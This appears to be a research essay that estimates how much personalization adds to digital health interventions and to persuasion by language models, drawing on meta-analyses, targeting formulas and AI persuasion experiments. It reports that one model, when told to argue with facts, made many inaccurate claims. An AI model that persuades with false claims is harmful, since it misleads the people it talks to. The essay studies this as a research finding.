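Effects usually shrink when the comparison group gets something useful. *Effectiveness of Digital Interventions for Reducing Behavioral Risks of Cardiovascular Disease* summarizes a meta-analysis of 34 trials of computer programs for smoking and drinking. The programs beat placebo-like conditions by 0.22 SD and active comparisons by 0.10 SD, and their effects were mostly near zero when compared with active treatments. *The effectiveness of adapted psychological interventions for people from ethnic minority groups* reports a similar drop for therapies adapted to a patient's culture, from 0.85 SD against waiting lists or no treatment to 0.43 SD against active controls.

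Yang and colleagues could pool step counts from only four randomized trials. The average gain was 534 steps a day, with a 95% interval from −79 to 1,147, and the trials disagreed widely:

| What the comparison group got | People | Difference in daily steps |
|---|---|---|
| Exercise education video | 39 | +1,327 |
| Fitbit and blood pressure monitor | 602 | +489 |
| Fitbit, scale and website | 280 | +371 |
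| Step-counter app | 176 | −202 (not significant) |

The gain is largest when the comparison is a video and disappears when it is an app. The four trials also differed in size and in the people they recruited, so they can't establish that the comparison group explains the difference. Yang and colleagues describe the first two comparison groups as usual care or no intervention, but a Fitbit can itself encourage walking.

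Three small trials in their review came closer to isolating the effect of adaptation. One compared adaptive reminders with reminders at random times, another compared personalized exercise suggestions with partly random ones, and the third compared personal activity thresholds with thresholds based on the group average. None found a significant difference in activity, though all were too small to rule out a useful gain. Hsu and colleagues describe a smoking trial in which quitting rates didn't differ significantly among people who received tailored messages, untailored messages or usual care.

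This pattern doesn't appear in every review. Von Lützow and colleagues found no significant difference between types of comparison group (p = 0.80), and their estimate against alternative programs was 0.16 SD, about the same as the overall average.

Wang and Miller's 0.89 SD is harder to dismiss, because it comes from 21 comparisons with other treatments. But two treatments can differ in more than adaptation. If a human coach adds 0.4 SD and adaptive messages add 0.1 SD, a trial that compares the whole package with a leaflet will show an effect of 0.5 SD for the "adaptive program", even though adaptation added only 0.1 SD. Wang and Miller found larger effects when both a person and an algorithm chose the feedback, so human attention may account for some of their average. In Yang and colleagues' review, 14 of the 37 programs involved human support.

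### Small trials and unpublished results

Suppose adaptation truly adds 0.10 SD, and many teams test it with 25 people in each group. At that size, a benefit is significant only if the observed effect is at least 0.57 SD, so about one trial in twenty will find a significant benefit. If journals publish only those trials, the average published effect will be about 0.69 SD. With 1,000 people in each group, about 61% of trials will find a significant benefit, and the average published effect will be 0.13 SD.

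This could explain much of the gap between PEARL and the older reviews. Xu and Smit's 21 effect sizes came from only 592 people, and the largest gain in Yang and colleagues' table came from the smallest trial. It is less likely to explain the result from von Lützow and colleagues, whose plots of effect size against precision looked fairly symmetrical. Such plots are usually lopsided when weak results from small trials are missing.

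### Self-reported outcomes

People who have received messages about exercise for weeks may report exercising more without doing so. If both groups in a trial exercise for 100 minutes a week but the program group reports 120, the trial will find a benefit of 0.25 SD when reports have an SD of 80 minutes. The largest between-group increase in exercise that Yang and colleagues list, about 200 minutes a week, was self-reported by pregnant women.

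Self-reported effects aren't always larger than measured ones, though. In a Japanese trial in the same review, tailored messages added 16 minutes a day of activity at a raised heart rate but had no significant effect on self-reported activity. Self-reporting also can't explain Xu and Smit's 0.77 SD, because they included only objectively measured outcomes.

### Matching messages to motives

The review by Joyal-Desmarais and colleagues is the most serious challenge to a small estimate, because all 702 of its studies were experiments that compared one persuasive message with another. In a typical study, people who want to make contacts might be told that volunteering is good for networking, while altruistic people are told that it helps society. Messages matched to people's motives did better by r = 0.20, or about 0.40 SD.

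Part of that advantage comes from comparisons with messages that clash with people's motives. Matched messages gained 0.63 SD over clashing messages, compared with 0.35 SD over generic ones. Joyal-Desmarais, Rothman and Snyder (2025) point out in *Achieving persuasion or avoiding resistance?* that studies often confuse the benefit of a match with the harm of a mismatch. If a matched message does 0.2 SD better than a neutral one and a mismatched message does 0.2 SD worse, the difference between them is 0.4 SD, twice the matched message's gain over the neutral one.

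Publication bias doesn't seem to explain the rest. Joyal-Desmarais and colleagues ran 152 tests of whether features such as sample size, missing results or publication in a journal were associated with larger or smaller effects. Thirty-two were significant, with 18 suggesting that the estimates were too high and 14 that they were too low. They say chance could account for much of this, but chance alone would produce only about eight significant results if the tests were independent. The tests overlap, so a few real patterns could have produced many of the 32. Still, the significant results point in both directions, which makes it less likely that the effects are greatly inflated overall. Dissertations also did not show significantly smaller effects overall than journal articles.

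Plots of the main comparisons also showed no strong sign of missing studies. The exception was tests of whether each of two groups responds better to the message designed for it, where many results were only just statistically significant. These tests made up only about a tenth of the effect sizes.

A better reason for caution is that the experiments differ from months of messages on a phone. Nearly two-thirds used students. Effects were smaller with repeated messages, declined over time, and fell below r = 0.10 among patients. The effects also varied widely. About 95% of new results should fall between −0.81 and 1.77 SD, so matching could easily backfire in a particular case.

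In the main comparisons, the effect was unexpectedly larger for observed behaviour (0.36 SD) than for self-reported behaviour (0.15 SD). Smoking trials may have lowered the self-reported figure, because smoking is difficult to change. The result for observed behaviour is evidence that a well-matched message can sometimes change behaviour more than PEARL's prompts did.

### Immediate behaviour and lasting results

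Reviews can also reach different averages because they count different outcomes. *Application of Just-in-Time Adaptive Interventions in Dietary Health Management* (Li, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 20 studies with 2,948 participants. Programs fairly consistently improved behaviors such as fruit and vegetable intake, salt restriction and food logging. Results for weight, blood pressure and blood sugar were inconsistent, and most studies showed no clear advantage over a comparison group.

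Lasting results take longer to appear and depend on many things besides the program. But nine of the 20 studies weren't randomized, so some of the more consistent short-term gains may also reflect changes that would have happened anyway.

### Could the larger estimates still be right?

Many programs called adaptive barely adapt, so their results may understate what good adaptation could do. In *Beyond the current state of just-in-time adaptive interventions in mental health*, van Genugten, Thong and colleagues (2025) found only five mental health programs labeled JITAIs. Three relied on reports from users or clinicians instead of sensors, and the reviewers found no empirical support for the rules used to decide when to send help. Only eight of the 23 programs in the review by von Lützow and colleagues adapted to a person's current state. Krebs and colleagues found that programs that kept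 reassessing people maintained their effects better over time than programs based on one assessment.

One study in Yang and colleagues' review found a large advantage for context-aware messages over fixed ones. Among 58 office workers in Qatar, the rate of breaks from sitting was 53% with context-aware messages and 20% with fixed ones. The researchers didn't randomize participants, so the groups may have differed from the start, but the result is a good reason to run a larger randomized trial.

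Clinical groups may also respond more, as DIAMANTE's clinic patients seemed to. Yang and colleagues found larger gains in people with health problems, but those trials also had different comparison groups. In the motive-matching experiments, however, effects were smaller among patients. PEARL and StayWell both used learning algorithms and still produced small gains, so poor adaptation in older programs doesn't justify adopting an estimate near 0.89 SD.

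### Which comparisons should inform a forecast about AI?

To forecast how much personal information adds to an AI system's persuasiveness, we should use trials in which both groups get the same number of messages and only the method of choosing them differs. If a generic message from a model shifts opinions by 0.20 SD, adding the 0.08 SD from PEARL and StayWell gives 0.28 SD for a personalized message. Adding Wang and Miller's 0.89 SD instead gives 1.09 SD, but much of the 0.89 SD could come from coaching, weak comparison groups or selective publication.

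The better starting estimate for repeated prompts meant to change habits is 0.08 SD. The 0.35 SD advantage of motive-matched over generic messages is more relevant to a single message meant to change an attitude, though it probably overstates the effect outside experiments. Direct tests with language models should count for more than either estimate.

A system that predicts people's motives will sometimes be wrong. If a correct match increases the effect by 0.2 SD relative to a generic message and a mismatch reduces it by 0.2 SD, the average gain is only 0.1 SD when the system is right three times out of four, and zero when it is right half the time.

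## How much could perfect targeting add?

Trials show what particular programs achieved with the data and messages they had. To estimate how much a better program could add, we can calculate the gain from predicting everyone's response perfectly, then recalculate it with realistic accuracy. The result depends heavily on whether the program chooses whom to message or what to say.

### When differences between people are useful

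Adaptation can help only if the effects of messages vary across people or moments, but that variation isn't enough. Suppose the walking reminder adds 60 steps a day for retired people and 20 for office workers. Sending it to everyone is still the best policy. As Li and Brunskill (2026) point out in *A Statistical Test for the Benefits of Personalizing Interventions*, personalization beats the best single option only if different people do best with different options. The program must also be able to predict which option is best for each person.

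Li and Brunskill tested for such gains in several datasets. They found no evidence that personalizing the choice between a drug, psychotherapy or both would help patients with chronic depression. An earlier analysis had tried to personalize treatment using 50 patient characteristics, but the resulting rule gave everyone both treatments. Personalization did help with jokes. Choosing among ten popular jokes based on a person's ratings of 90 others raised the average rating by 0.134 points out of 5. Taste in jokes varies a lot, and it's hard to imagine a better predictor of it than 90 earlier ratings.

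Prompts for online students are closer to health messages. Among 199,517 people, using six characteristics to choose each person's prompt raised course completion by an estimated 0.18 percentage points over the best single option. Li and Brunskill conclude that any gain would be very small. They report a confidence interval of ±0.26 points, but in their other examples the figure after the ± matches the standard error, so the 95% interval is probably about −0.3 to 0.7 points. At a typical completion rate of 10%, the top of that interval is about 0.02 SD.

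### Choosing whom to message

Suppose a message's true effect varies between people in a normal distribution with mean m, which is above zero, and standard deviation s. Messaging everyone gives an average effect of m. A program with perfect predictions would message only the people who benefit, and its gain over messaging everyone would be

s·φ(m/s) − m·Φ(−m/s)

Here φ is the height of the standard normal curve, and Φ(−m/s) is the share of people for whom the message backfires. The gain is the harm the program avoids by not sending those people the message.

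Suppose m and s are both 0.05 SD, or about 75 steps a day for PEARL's participants. The message then backfires for 16% of people, and perfect targeting adds 0.05 × 0.242 − 0.05 × 0.159 = 0.004 SD, or 6 steps a day. The gain is small because the other 84% get the message either way, and the 16% would have lost an average of only about 39 steps a day.

Real predictions are imperfect. If their correlation with the true effects is r, the predicted effects have a standard deviation of r·s, which replaces s in the formula. With r = 0.5, the predicted effect is negative for only 2.3% of people, and the gain falls to 0.0002 SD, or about a third of a step.

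Effects may not follow a normal distribution, but that can't change the result very much. Sánchez-Becerra (2023), in *Robust inference for the treatment effect variance in experiments using machine learning*, proves that for any distribution the gain is at most

(−|m| + √(s² + m²)) / 2

where s is the standard deviation of the effects that the available data can predict. With m = s = 0.05, the maximum is 0.010 SD. The gain reaches this level if about 85% of people gain 0.07 SD from the message and the rest lose the same amount.

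Large differences between people don't guarantee a large gain either. Sánchez-Becerra reanalysed an experiment in Malawi that told parents how their children were doing at school. The effect varied with the children's test scores by 0.40 SD for parents' beliefs and by 0.16 SD for how parents divided scholarship lottery tickets between their children. Yet the most that targeting could add was nearly the same for both, 0.079 and 0.074 SD. The formula implies that the average effect was about 0.4 SD for beliefs and close to zero for the tickets, so there was much less reason to withhold the information when the aim was to change beliefs.

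These calculations leave out the harm from interrupting people. If each message also does 0.05 SD of harm by making people less responsive later, the average net effect is zero and the gain from perfect targeting rises to 0.02 SD. With r = 0.5, the gain is 0.01 SD. Programs that risk tiring people therefore have more to gain from choosing when not to send a message.

### Choosing what to say

Now suppose that everyone gets a message and the program chooses among K of them. All K messages have the same average effect, but each person's response to each message departs from that average independently, with a standard deviation of v. The program picks the message with the highest predicted effect. Its gain over a random choice, or over sending everyone the same message, is

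r·v·E[max of K standard normal draws]

The last term is the average value of the highest of K random draws from a standard normal distribution. For six draws it is 1.27. With v = 0.05 and r = 0.5, the gain is 0.5 × 0.05 × 1.27 = 0.03 SD, or about 48 steps a day. The table gives the gain in SD for other cases with v = 0.05.

| Number of messages | r = 0.25 | r = 0.5 | r = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.007 | 0.014 | 0.028 |
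| 6 | 0.016 | 0.032 | 0.063 |
| 12 | 0.020 | 0.041 | 0.081 |
| 100 | 0.031 | 0.063 | 0.125 |

At r = 0.5, choosing among six messages adds about 150 times as much as choosing whom to message. Knowing more about people rarely changes whom the program messages, because sending a message that helps on average is already the right decision for most of them. But if six messages are equally good on average, any one of them is the wrong choice for five people in six, so a prediction can improve the choice for almost anyone.

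The second formula also applies to timing when the number of messages is fixed. Suppose a program sends one reminder a day at one of five possible moments, and the reminder's effect varies between moments with a standard deviation of 0.05. Choosing the moment using predictions with r = 0.5 adds 0.03 SD to the reminder's effect on the next outcome.

PEARL and StayWell found a gain of about 0.08 SD, though the interval includes 0.03. If all of that gain came from personalizing among twelve options, r·v would have to be about 0.05, for example with r = 0.5 and v = 0.10. Responses may vary that much, or some of the gain may have come from options that worked better for everyone.

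### Which assumptions matter most?

The assumption of independent responses probably makes the estimate too high. Someone who ignores one walking message is likely to ignore the others. A difference between people that applies to every message doesn't help a program choose among messages. If a person's responses to any two messages correlate at ρ, the gain shrinks by a factor of √(1 − ρ), so a correlation of 0.75 halves it. *A Unified Framework to Prioritize Population and Precision Health Research* (2026) compares giving each person their best option with giving everyone the option that is best on average, and the value it calculates also depends strongly on a correlation parameter.

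Unequal average effects can reduce the gain even more. With two equally good messages, v = 0.05 and r = 0.5, personalization adds 0.014 SD. If one message is better by 0.05 SD on average, personalization adds only 0.001 SD over sending everyone that message. An ordinary test can identify the better message, and political campaigns already run many such tests. *How experiments help campaigns persuade voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) analysed tests of 617 advertisements on more than 500,000 people.

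Evidence on v is mixed. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck's *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context* reports 59 experiments with 34,000 people during the 2016 US presidential campaign. On average, an advertisement moved a candidate's rating by 0.05 points on a five-point scale, and Democrats, Republicans and independents responded about equally.

Targeting helped more with issue advertisements. *Study: Microtargeting works, just not the way people think*, from MIT News, describes an experiment by Ben Tappin and colleagues on immigration reform and universal basic income. Choosing each person's advertisement by one characteristic, such as party, was up to 70% more effective than showing everyone the best single advertisement. If the best single advertisement had an effect of 0.05 SD, a 70% gain would add 0.035 SD, so a large relative gain can still be a small change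 in opinion. Using up to four characteristics didn't help further, and the benefit varied considerably between the two policies. The two studies may disagree because people had probably made up their minds more firmly about the presidential candidates than about these policies.

### The cost of learning

So far, r has been a given, but a program has to learn its predictions from noisy outcomes. Suppose it tries each of six messages n times on one person, whose outcomes vary from day to day with an SD of 1. The average outcome for each message then predicts its true effect with a correlation of

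r = v / √(v² + 1/n)

With v = 0.05, reaching r = 0.5 takes 133 tries of each message, or 800 days at one message a day. After 60 days, with ten tries of each, r is 0.16, and choosing the message with the best average adds only 0.01 SD. That message will appear about 0.4 SD better than average, almost entirely by chance.

Statisticians call this the optimizer's curse or the winner's curse, and the usual remedy is to test a rule on data that wasn't used to choose it. Even then, a single split of the data can mislead. Li and Brunskill repeatedly split the depression data in half at random, learned a rule on one half, and tested it on the other. Personalization showed a significant benefit in 8% of the splits. A rule learned from too little data can also do worse than the best single option, because finding the best option for each kind of person takes much more data than finding the best one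 overall.

The difficulty remains even in very large trials. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) uses data from 680,000 pharmacy patients to learn who should get which of 22 texts about flu vaccination. The method's most cautious policy still assigns every patient's text partly at random.

Regret is the usual measure of how much a program loses while learning which option is best. Švihrová, Dei Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Designing digital health interventions with causal inference and multi-armed bandits*, define it as the reward from always choosing the best option minus the reward the program collected. In the example above, a person who gets random messages for 800 days loses an average of 0.06 SD a day. A program can reduce this loss by pooling data. With 1,000 similar people, it can try each message about 167 times in a single day, but it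 learns only which message suits that kind of person, not how an individual differs from the group.

### Did HeartSteps personalize?

A learning algorithm can also appear to personalize when it has learned nothing. If someone happens to walk a lot after her first few suggestions, the algorithm will predict that suggestions help her. Each day's prediction reuses nearly all the data behind the previous one, so a few chance results early on can produce weeks of consistent predictions.

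Ghosh, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Did we personalize?*, tested for this in a later HeartSteps trial of 91 people with high blood pressure. After a week of random suggestions, a Thompson sampling algorithm set the chance of sending a suggestion at five moments a day, learning separately for each person. The team counted a user as apparently personalized if the algorithm predicted, either at least 90% or at most 10% of the time, that sending a suggestion would help. Of the 63 users with enough data, 18 met this criterion.

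The team then reran the algorithm in 500 simulated trials where suggestions had no effect. They kept each user's recorded circumstances and the unexplained ups and downs in her walking. About 20% of the simulated trials produced a count at least as extreme as 18, so the observed count could easily be due to chance.

A closer look, however, gives decent evidence that the algorithm learned something real. For 17 of the 18 users, it had predicted a benefit nearly all the time, and no simulated trial produced that many such users. Chance mostly produced users for whom suggestions seemed unhelpful. Tested individually, 13 of the 18 showed patterns that rarely arose in their own simulations. But for most of these users, the algorithm learned that suggestions help at almost any time, so a program that sent suggestions to everyone would have treated them much the same way.

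There is better evidence that the algorithm learned to distinguish between moments. For 39 of 60 users, it consistently predicted a different benefit depending on whether their walking at that time of day had recently been more or less variable than usual. For most of these users, it predicted a larger benefit when their walking had been less variable. For 7 of 12 users, predictions consistently differed depending on whether the person was at home or work or somewhere else. Both counts were higher than in any of the corresponding simulations. The designers had also expected app use the day before to matter, but it made a consistent difference for only 4 of 43 users, fewer than chance typically produced.

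The simulations assume that the algorithm's model of walking is correct, and they test only for luck in which moments got suggestions. They also don't measure how many steps the algorithm's choices added, so personalization could be real but too small to matter.

### What would raise the ceiling?

The gain from choosing a message is proportional to both r and v, but it grows slowly with the number of messages. With six messages, raising r from 0.5 to 0.8 through better data would increase the gain from 0.03 to 0.05 SD. Sánchez-Becerra shows that, in principle, more data about people can only increase the share of differences that a program can predict, but some predictors stop working in new settings. *Effect-Invariant Mechanisms for Policy Generalization* (Saengkyongam, Pfister and colleagues, 2024) found, in tests based partly on mobile health data, that a rule using only predictors whose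 relation to the effect stayed stable worked better in new settings than a rule using all predictors.

More varied messages may help more than extra data. Doubling v doubles the gain, while going from six messages to a thousand multiplies it by only 2.6, even if the program predicts responses to all thousand equally well. A thousand rewordings of one reminder would add almost nothing, because each person would respond to all of them in much the same way.

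The US Army has a similar problem in matching recruits to jobs. *Improving Classification Efficiency by Restructuring Army Job Families* (Johnson, Zeidner and Leaman, 1992) reports simulations in which replacing nine groups of jobs with 23, designed to make better use of differences between recruits, raised average predicted performance by 177%. In a separate simulation, adding 20 tests to the existing nine raised it by 29%. The two simulations used different sets of jobs, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that having more distinct options can matter more than knowing more about each person.

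Language models can easily write such options. In *Tailored Behavior-Change Messaging for Physical Activity* (2025), 54 people gave messages personalized by a model an average rating of 3.79 to 3.89 out of 5, compared with 2.62 to 2.76 for messages selected by a bandit or at random. The bandit made little difference with or without the model, so most of the improvement came from the model's writing. But the improvement could be due to better prose rather than personalization, and people may like a message without acting on it. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* found no clear advantage for customized political messages over a generic one.

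Longer use gives a program more useful data about a person only if the person's responses stay the same. Švihrová and colleagues point out that bandit algorithms rely on this assumption, which typically doesn't hold for people who are changing their habits. A common remedy is to give recent data more weight. But if the program in the 800-day example used only the last 60 days of data, r would stay at about 0.16 no matter how long the person used it.

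## How much does personal information help a language model persuade?

One of the largest experiments on persuasion by language models found that personal information adds very little. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on 76,977 UK adults across 707 political issues. Giving a model information about the person it was talking to moved opinions by an extra 0.43 points on a 100-point scale (95% interval 0.22 to 0.64). Conversations moved opinions by about 9.4 points on average, so personal information made the models roughly 5% more persuasive.

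That figure measures what personalization adds, because it comes from comparing an AI that had personal information with one that didn't. Some widely cited results instead compare a personalized AI with a human, which mixes the effect of the personal information with every other difference between the model and a person.

### What made the models persuasive?

Participants in these experiments rated their agreement with a political statement, chatted for two to ten turns with a model instructed to argue for one side, and then rated their agreement again. The average conversation lasted nine minutes. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

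Hackenburg and colleagues supplied personal information in three ways. The simplest method put the person's first rating, and her written explanation of it, into the model's prompt. The second trained the model further on data that also included nine facts about each participant, such as age, gender and party. The third used a reward model, a second model that predicts how much each possible reply will change someone's mind. At every turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies, and the reward model picked one using all the personal data. None of these methods added more than one point.

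Other changes to the models mattered more:

| Change | Extra movement (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Adding personal information | 0.43 |
| Telling the model to argue with facts and evidence, instead of just to be persuasive | 2.29 |
| Adding a reward model to open-source models | 2.32 |
| Adding a reward model to commercial models | 0.63 |
| Using OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | 3.50 |
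| Training a model with ten times the computing power | 1.59 |
| Holding a conversation instead of showing a 200-word message | 2.94 to 3.60 |

The two versions of GPT-4o were probably the same size and differed in their post-training, the training a developer does after a model has learned from its main body of text. That difference increased persuasion eight times as much as personal information did.

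The more persuasive models mostly gave more information. Across the eight persuasion strategies, each additional fact-checkable claim was associated with 0.30 more points of persuasion. By that measure, personal information adds as much persuasion as between one and two extra claims. This is a correlation, so adding a claim may not have exactly that effect. But reward models also increased the number of claims most where they increased persuasion most, which is consistent with information making models more persuasive.

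Many of the extra claims were wrong. When researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts, it made more than 25 claims per conversation, and 62% were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The errors themselves probably didn't make it more persuasive, because when the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive.

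A month after conversations with GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the persuasive effect remained. Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated that combining the best model, prompt, training and personalization would move people by 15.9 points, or 26.5 points among those who disagreed at the start. Most of the gain over the average conversation would presumably come from the model, prompt and training, since personalization added so little by itself.

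### What the 0.43 points leave out

Even the models without personal information could tailor their arguments somewhat, because people reveal a lot about themselves in a nine-minute conversation. If someone writes that she opposes a new railway because it would run past her house, any competent model can respond to that. The 0.43 points therefore measure the effect of adding a profile to what people already reveal in conversation.

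Responding to what people say could have a larger effect. Conversations moved people more than a single message did, by 2.94 points with GPT-4o and 3.60 points with GPT-4.5. But a conversation also gives a model more time and lets it make more claims, so tailoring probably accounts for only part of these differences. An experiment could measure that part by showing some people a conversation the model had held with someone else.

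The test of the reward model was also narrower than it sounds, because all the replies it chose from came from a model following the same instructions. It couldn't send facts to one person and a story to another. Choosing among a dozen versions of much the same argument can't add much, however well the reward model predicts each person's response.

Choosing a strategy for each person might not have helped much either, because telling the model to use facts beat the next-best strategy by about 0.9 points on average. If opinions have an SD of 25 points, people's responses to each strategy vary by 0.05 SD, and the program's predictions correlate with those responses at 0.5, then personalizing the choice between the top two strategies would add less than 0.1 points over telling the model to use facts with everyone.

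### Tailored messages from GPT-4

Earlier experiments with single messages also found no clear gain. In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) had GPT-4 write 200-word arguments on four political issues for 8,587 Americans. Some people got a generic argument, some got one tailored to between one and nine of their characteristics, such as age, religion and party, and others got one tailored to characteristics they didn't have.

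Generic arguments moved people by 6.20 points, correctly tailored ones by 4.83, and wrongly tailored ones by 3.12. The difference between correctly tailored and generic arguments wasn't significant (p = 0.226), which implies an interval for the effect of correct tailoring from a loss of about 3.6 points to a gain of 0.9. The experiment is therefore compatible with the 0.43-point gain that Hackenburg and colleagues later found, but not with a large gain.

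Correct tailoring did 1.7 points better than wrong tailoring, though that difference wasn't significant either. An experiment with only those two groups, like some of the motive-matching studies, might have made personalization look effective.

On two of the four issues, tailored arguments were significantly less persuasive than generic ones. For sanctions on China, a tailored argument moved people by 7.29 points and a generic one by 11.94. Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that GPT-4 may have relied on wrong or stereotyped ideas of what different groups believe. A model told that its reader is a religious 60-year-old may replace its best argument with one it associates with that group. Each extra characteristic given to the model added 0.13 points, which could have been chance.

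*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* reports two experiments from May 2024, one on immigration and one on what teachers may discuss in class. Each had about 1,800 participants, with roughly 310 in each condition. GPT-4's messages moved opinions by 2.5 to 4 points whether or not the model was given the reader's age, religion, income, occupation and politics. The experiments could reliably detect differences of about 2 points, so a gain of 0.43 points could easily have gone undetected.

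An analysis of the texts helps explain why the customized messages were no more persuasive than the generic ones. The research team had a model summarize the main argument of each message in one sentence. The summaries of the generic and customized messages overlapped heavily, even though their wording differed. The team wanted this overlap so that they would be testing customization and not the quality of the arguments. But it also means that GPT-4 mostly gave different people the same reasons in different words, which left little for personalization to improve.

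The 2024 results are out of date as measures of what AI can do, because the GPT-4 of 2023 and early 2024 is several generations old. Newer models may be better at predicting what will persuade someone. In their *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), Hackenburg and Margetts agree with their critics that the null result doesn't show that AI can't improve personalized persuasion. The 2025 experiments partly update these results. They included GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 and still found a gain of less than a point, but those models are now old too.

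### Choosing among tested messages

Microtargeting has worked better when researchers chose among pretested messages. In the experiment on immigration and basic income described earlier, Tappin, Wittenberg and colleagues (2023, *Quantifying the potential persuasive returns to political microtargeting*) found that targeting was up to 70% more effective than the best single message. According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, the experiment had over 5,000 people in four groups. One group read plain facts, one got messages chosen to suit their personal characteristics, one got random messages from the same set, and one got the message that had done best in advance tests.

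The targeted group's messages were based on data about how different kinds of people had responded, while GPT-4 had no such data. This could explain the different results, though the issues and messages also differed. A campaign could combine the two approaches by having a model write many distinct arguments, testing them, and then matching them to groups.

David Rand, one of the researchers, nevertheless told MIT News, "We didn't find much evidence that microtargeting works." He meant targeting on several characteristics at once, which did no better than targeting on one. This fits the finding that GPT-4 gained little from each extra characteristic. If one obvious fact about a person, such as party affiliation, provides most of the benefit, a detailed personal profile adds much less than people fear.

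### Ads for Rome and for sneakers

*The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) found stronger evidence for personalization. Across seven small studies with 1,788 people in total, 20 of 33 tests were significant. Most of these tests, however, compared how people responded to messages matched to their own personality or values with how they responded to messages written for someone else. For example, extraverts tended to prefer an iPhone ad written for someone "extraverted and enthusiastic" to one for someone reserved and quiet. As in the motive-matching studies, such a preference may arise partly because a mismatch makes a message less persuasive.

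Only the last study compared personalized messages with generic ones. Matz and colleagues knew the personalities of 297 people from earlier surveys. They had ChatGPT write each person an ad for a weekend in Rome and an ad for Nike sneakers, both tailored to that person's most distinctive trait. Everyone also saw a generic ad for each product. People rated how persuasive the ads were and said how much they would pay for the products.

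The personalized Rome ad was rated 0.24 points more persuasive on a seven-point scale, and people said they would pay $58 more for the trip. The differences for sneakers were in the same direction but weren't significant. Dividing by the standard deviation of people's answers, which can be calculated from another analysis in the paper, gives gains of 0.17 and 0.12 SD for Rome and 0.08 and 0.06 SD for sneakers. Comparing only the first ad each person saw gives larger but much less precise estimates, from 0.12 to 0.31 SD.

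Part of the gain may come from extra detail rather than personalization. Matz and colleagues print one generic Rome ad and three personalized ones, all longer than the generic ad. The outcomes were also limited to ratings and hypothetical prices, so people could say they would pay another $58 without spending anything. But the study may understate what personalization can do, because the team gave ChatGPT only one trait to work with. When they tried a fuller profile, it wrote one sentence for each trait instead of a coherent ad, though a newer model could probably do better.

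Two papers also report a benefit from tailoring political ads to personality. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* (Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky, 2024) describes four studies of how AI could automate such ads. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (Carrella, Simchon and colleagues, 2025) reports that pop-up warnings didn't remove the benefit. Matz and colleagues found no clear change when they told people that an AI had tailored the ads to different personalities. Disclosure may therefore be weak protection, at least against ads that work because people like them.

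### Did personal data help GPT-4 win debates?

The best-known evidence for AI personalization comes from *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025). The researchers had 900 people argue a randomly assigned side in a debate of about ten minutes against either another person or GPT-4. In half of the conditions, the opponent knew the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition before and after the debate.

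The headline result is that GPT-4 with personal data raised the odds of greater agreement by 81.2% (95% interval 26.0% to 160.7%). But that is relative to human opponents without personal data, so it combines the effect of replacing a human with GPT-4 and the effect of giving GPT-4 the data. The two parts multiply:

1.22 (GPT-4 instead of a human) × 1.49 (personal data for GPT-4) = 1.81

Salvi and colleagues directly compared GPT-4 with and without personal data and originally reported a significant difference, but this was due to a calculation error. In *Author Correction*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) report that personal data raised the odds by 48.7%, with an interval from a 2.9% decrease to a 127.6% increase (p = 0.07). They now write that they can't conclusively establish that personal data gave GPT-4 an advantage.

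To compare this with other experiments, we can convert an odds ratio (OR) to SD units:

d = ln(OR) × √3/π

The corrected gain is 0.40 × 0.55 = 0.22 SD, with an interval from −0.02 to 0.45. This is well above the gains in the political experiments, but it is weak evidence of a benefit, and the true gain could be close to zero. Only 150 people debated each version of GPT-4, and the experiment would have needed about 18 times as many to reliably detect a gain of 0.08 SD.

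It is also unclear what GPT-4 did with the personal information. Salvi and colleagues measured features of its writing, such as analytical style and emotional tone, and found little difference between the debates where it had the information and those where it didn't. GPT-4 could have chosen better arguments without changing its style, but the team had told it to write only one or two sentences at each stage, which left little room for elaborate tailoring.

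Personal data didn't appear to help human debaters. Their odds of persuading an opponent fell by 15.7% when they had it, though the uncertainty interval included a gain of 23%. They may have had no chance to use the information under time pressure.

Other comparisons between AI and humans are even less informative about personalization. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) found that models and people were almost equally persuasive on average (a difference of 0.02 SD), but only one of its 12 estimates involved personalization, and it came from this same debate experiment. In *LLM-Generated Ads* (Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues, 2025), people chose a model's personality-tailored ads 51.1% of the time and those of human experts 48.9% of the time. Both sets of ads were personalized, so the study shows that the model could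 tailor ads about as well as the experts, but not whether tailoring helped.

### Donation appeals

Few experiments measure whether personalization changes what people do with real money. In one that does, *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026), people saw six short social media posts from cancer charities and divided a ten-cent bonus between the charities and themselves. GPT-4.5 wrote half of the posts and humans wrote the rest. Some posts were generic, some matched the reader's age, gender, politics and religiosity, and some matched someone with the opposite traits.

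In the first study, with 658 people, personalized posts didn't raise significantly more money than generic ones. In the second, with 642 people, personalized posts received an average of 13.7% of the bonus each, compared with 11.1% for generic posts. The difference was 0.12 SD (interval 0.03 to 0.21), or about a quarter of a cent.

The gain in the second study may have come mostly from the human writers. The estimate averages human and AI posts, and Caffier and colleagues reused GPT-4.5's posts from the first study. The human posts were new, and this time the writers addressed people like themselves and competed for a $10 bonus. The difference in gains between human and AI posts wasn't significant, so GPT-4.5's personalization may have helped too. But readers in the second study rated the persuasiveness of its personalized posts at 4.93 out of 7 and its generic posts at 4.94.

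In the first study, readers rated posts that GPT-4.5 had personalized for a different kind of reader 0.34 SD less persuasive than generic posts and 0.24 SD less persuasive than correctly personalized ones.

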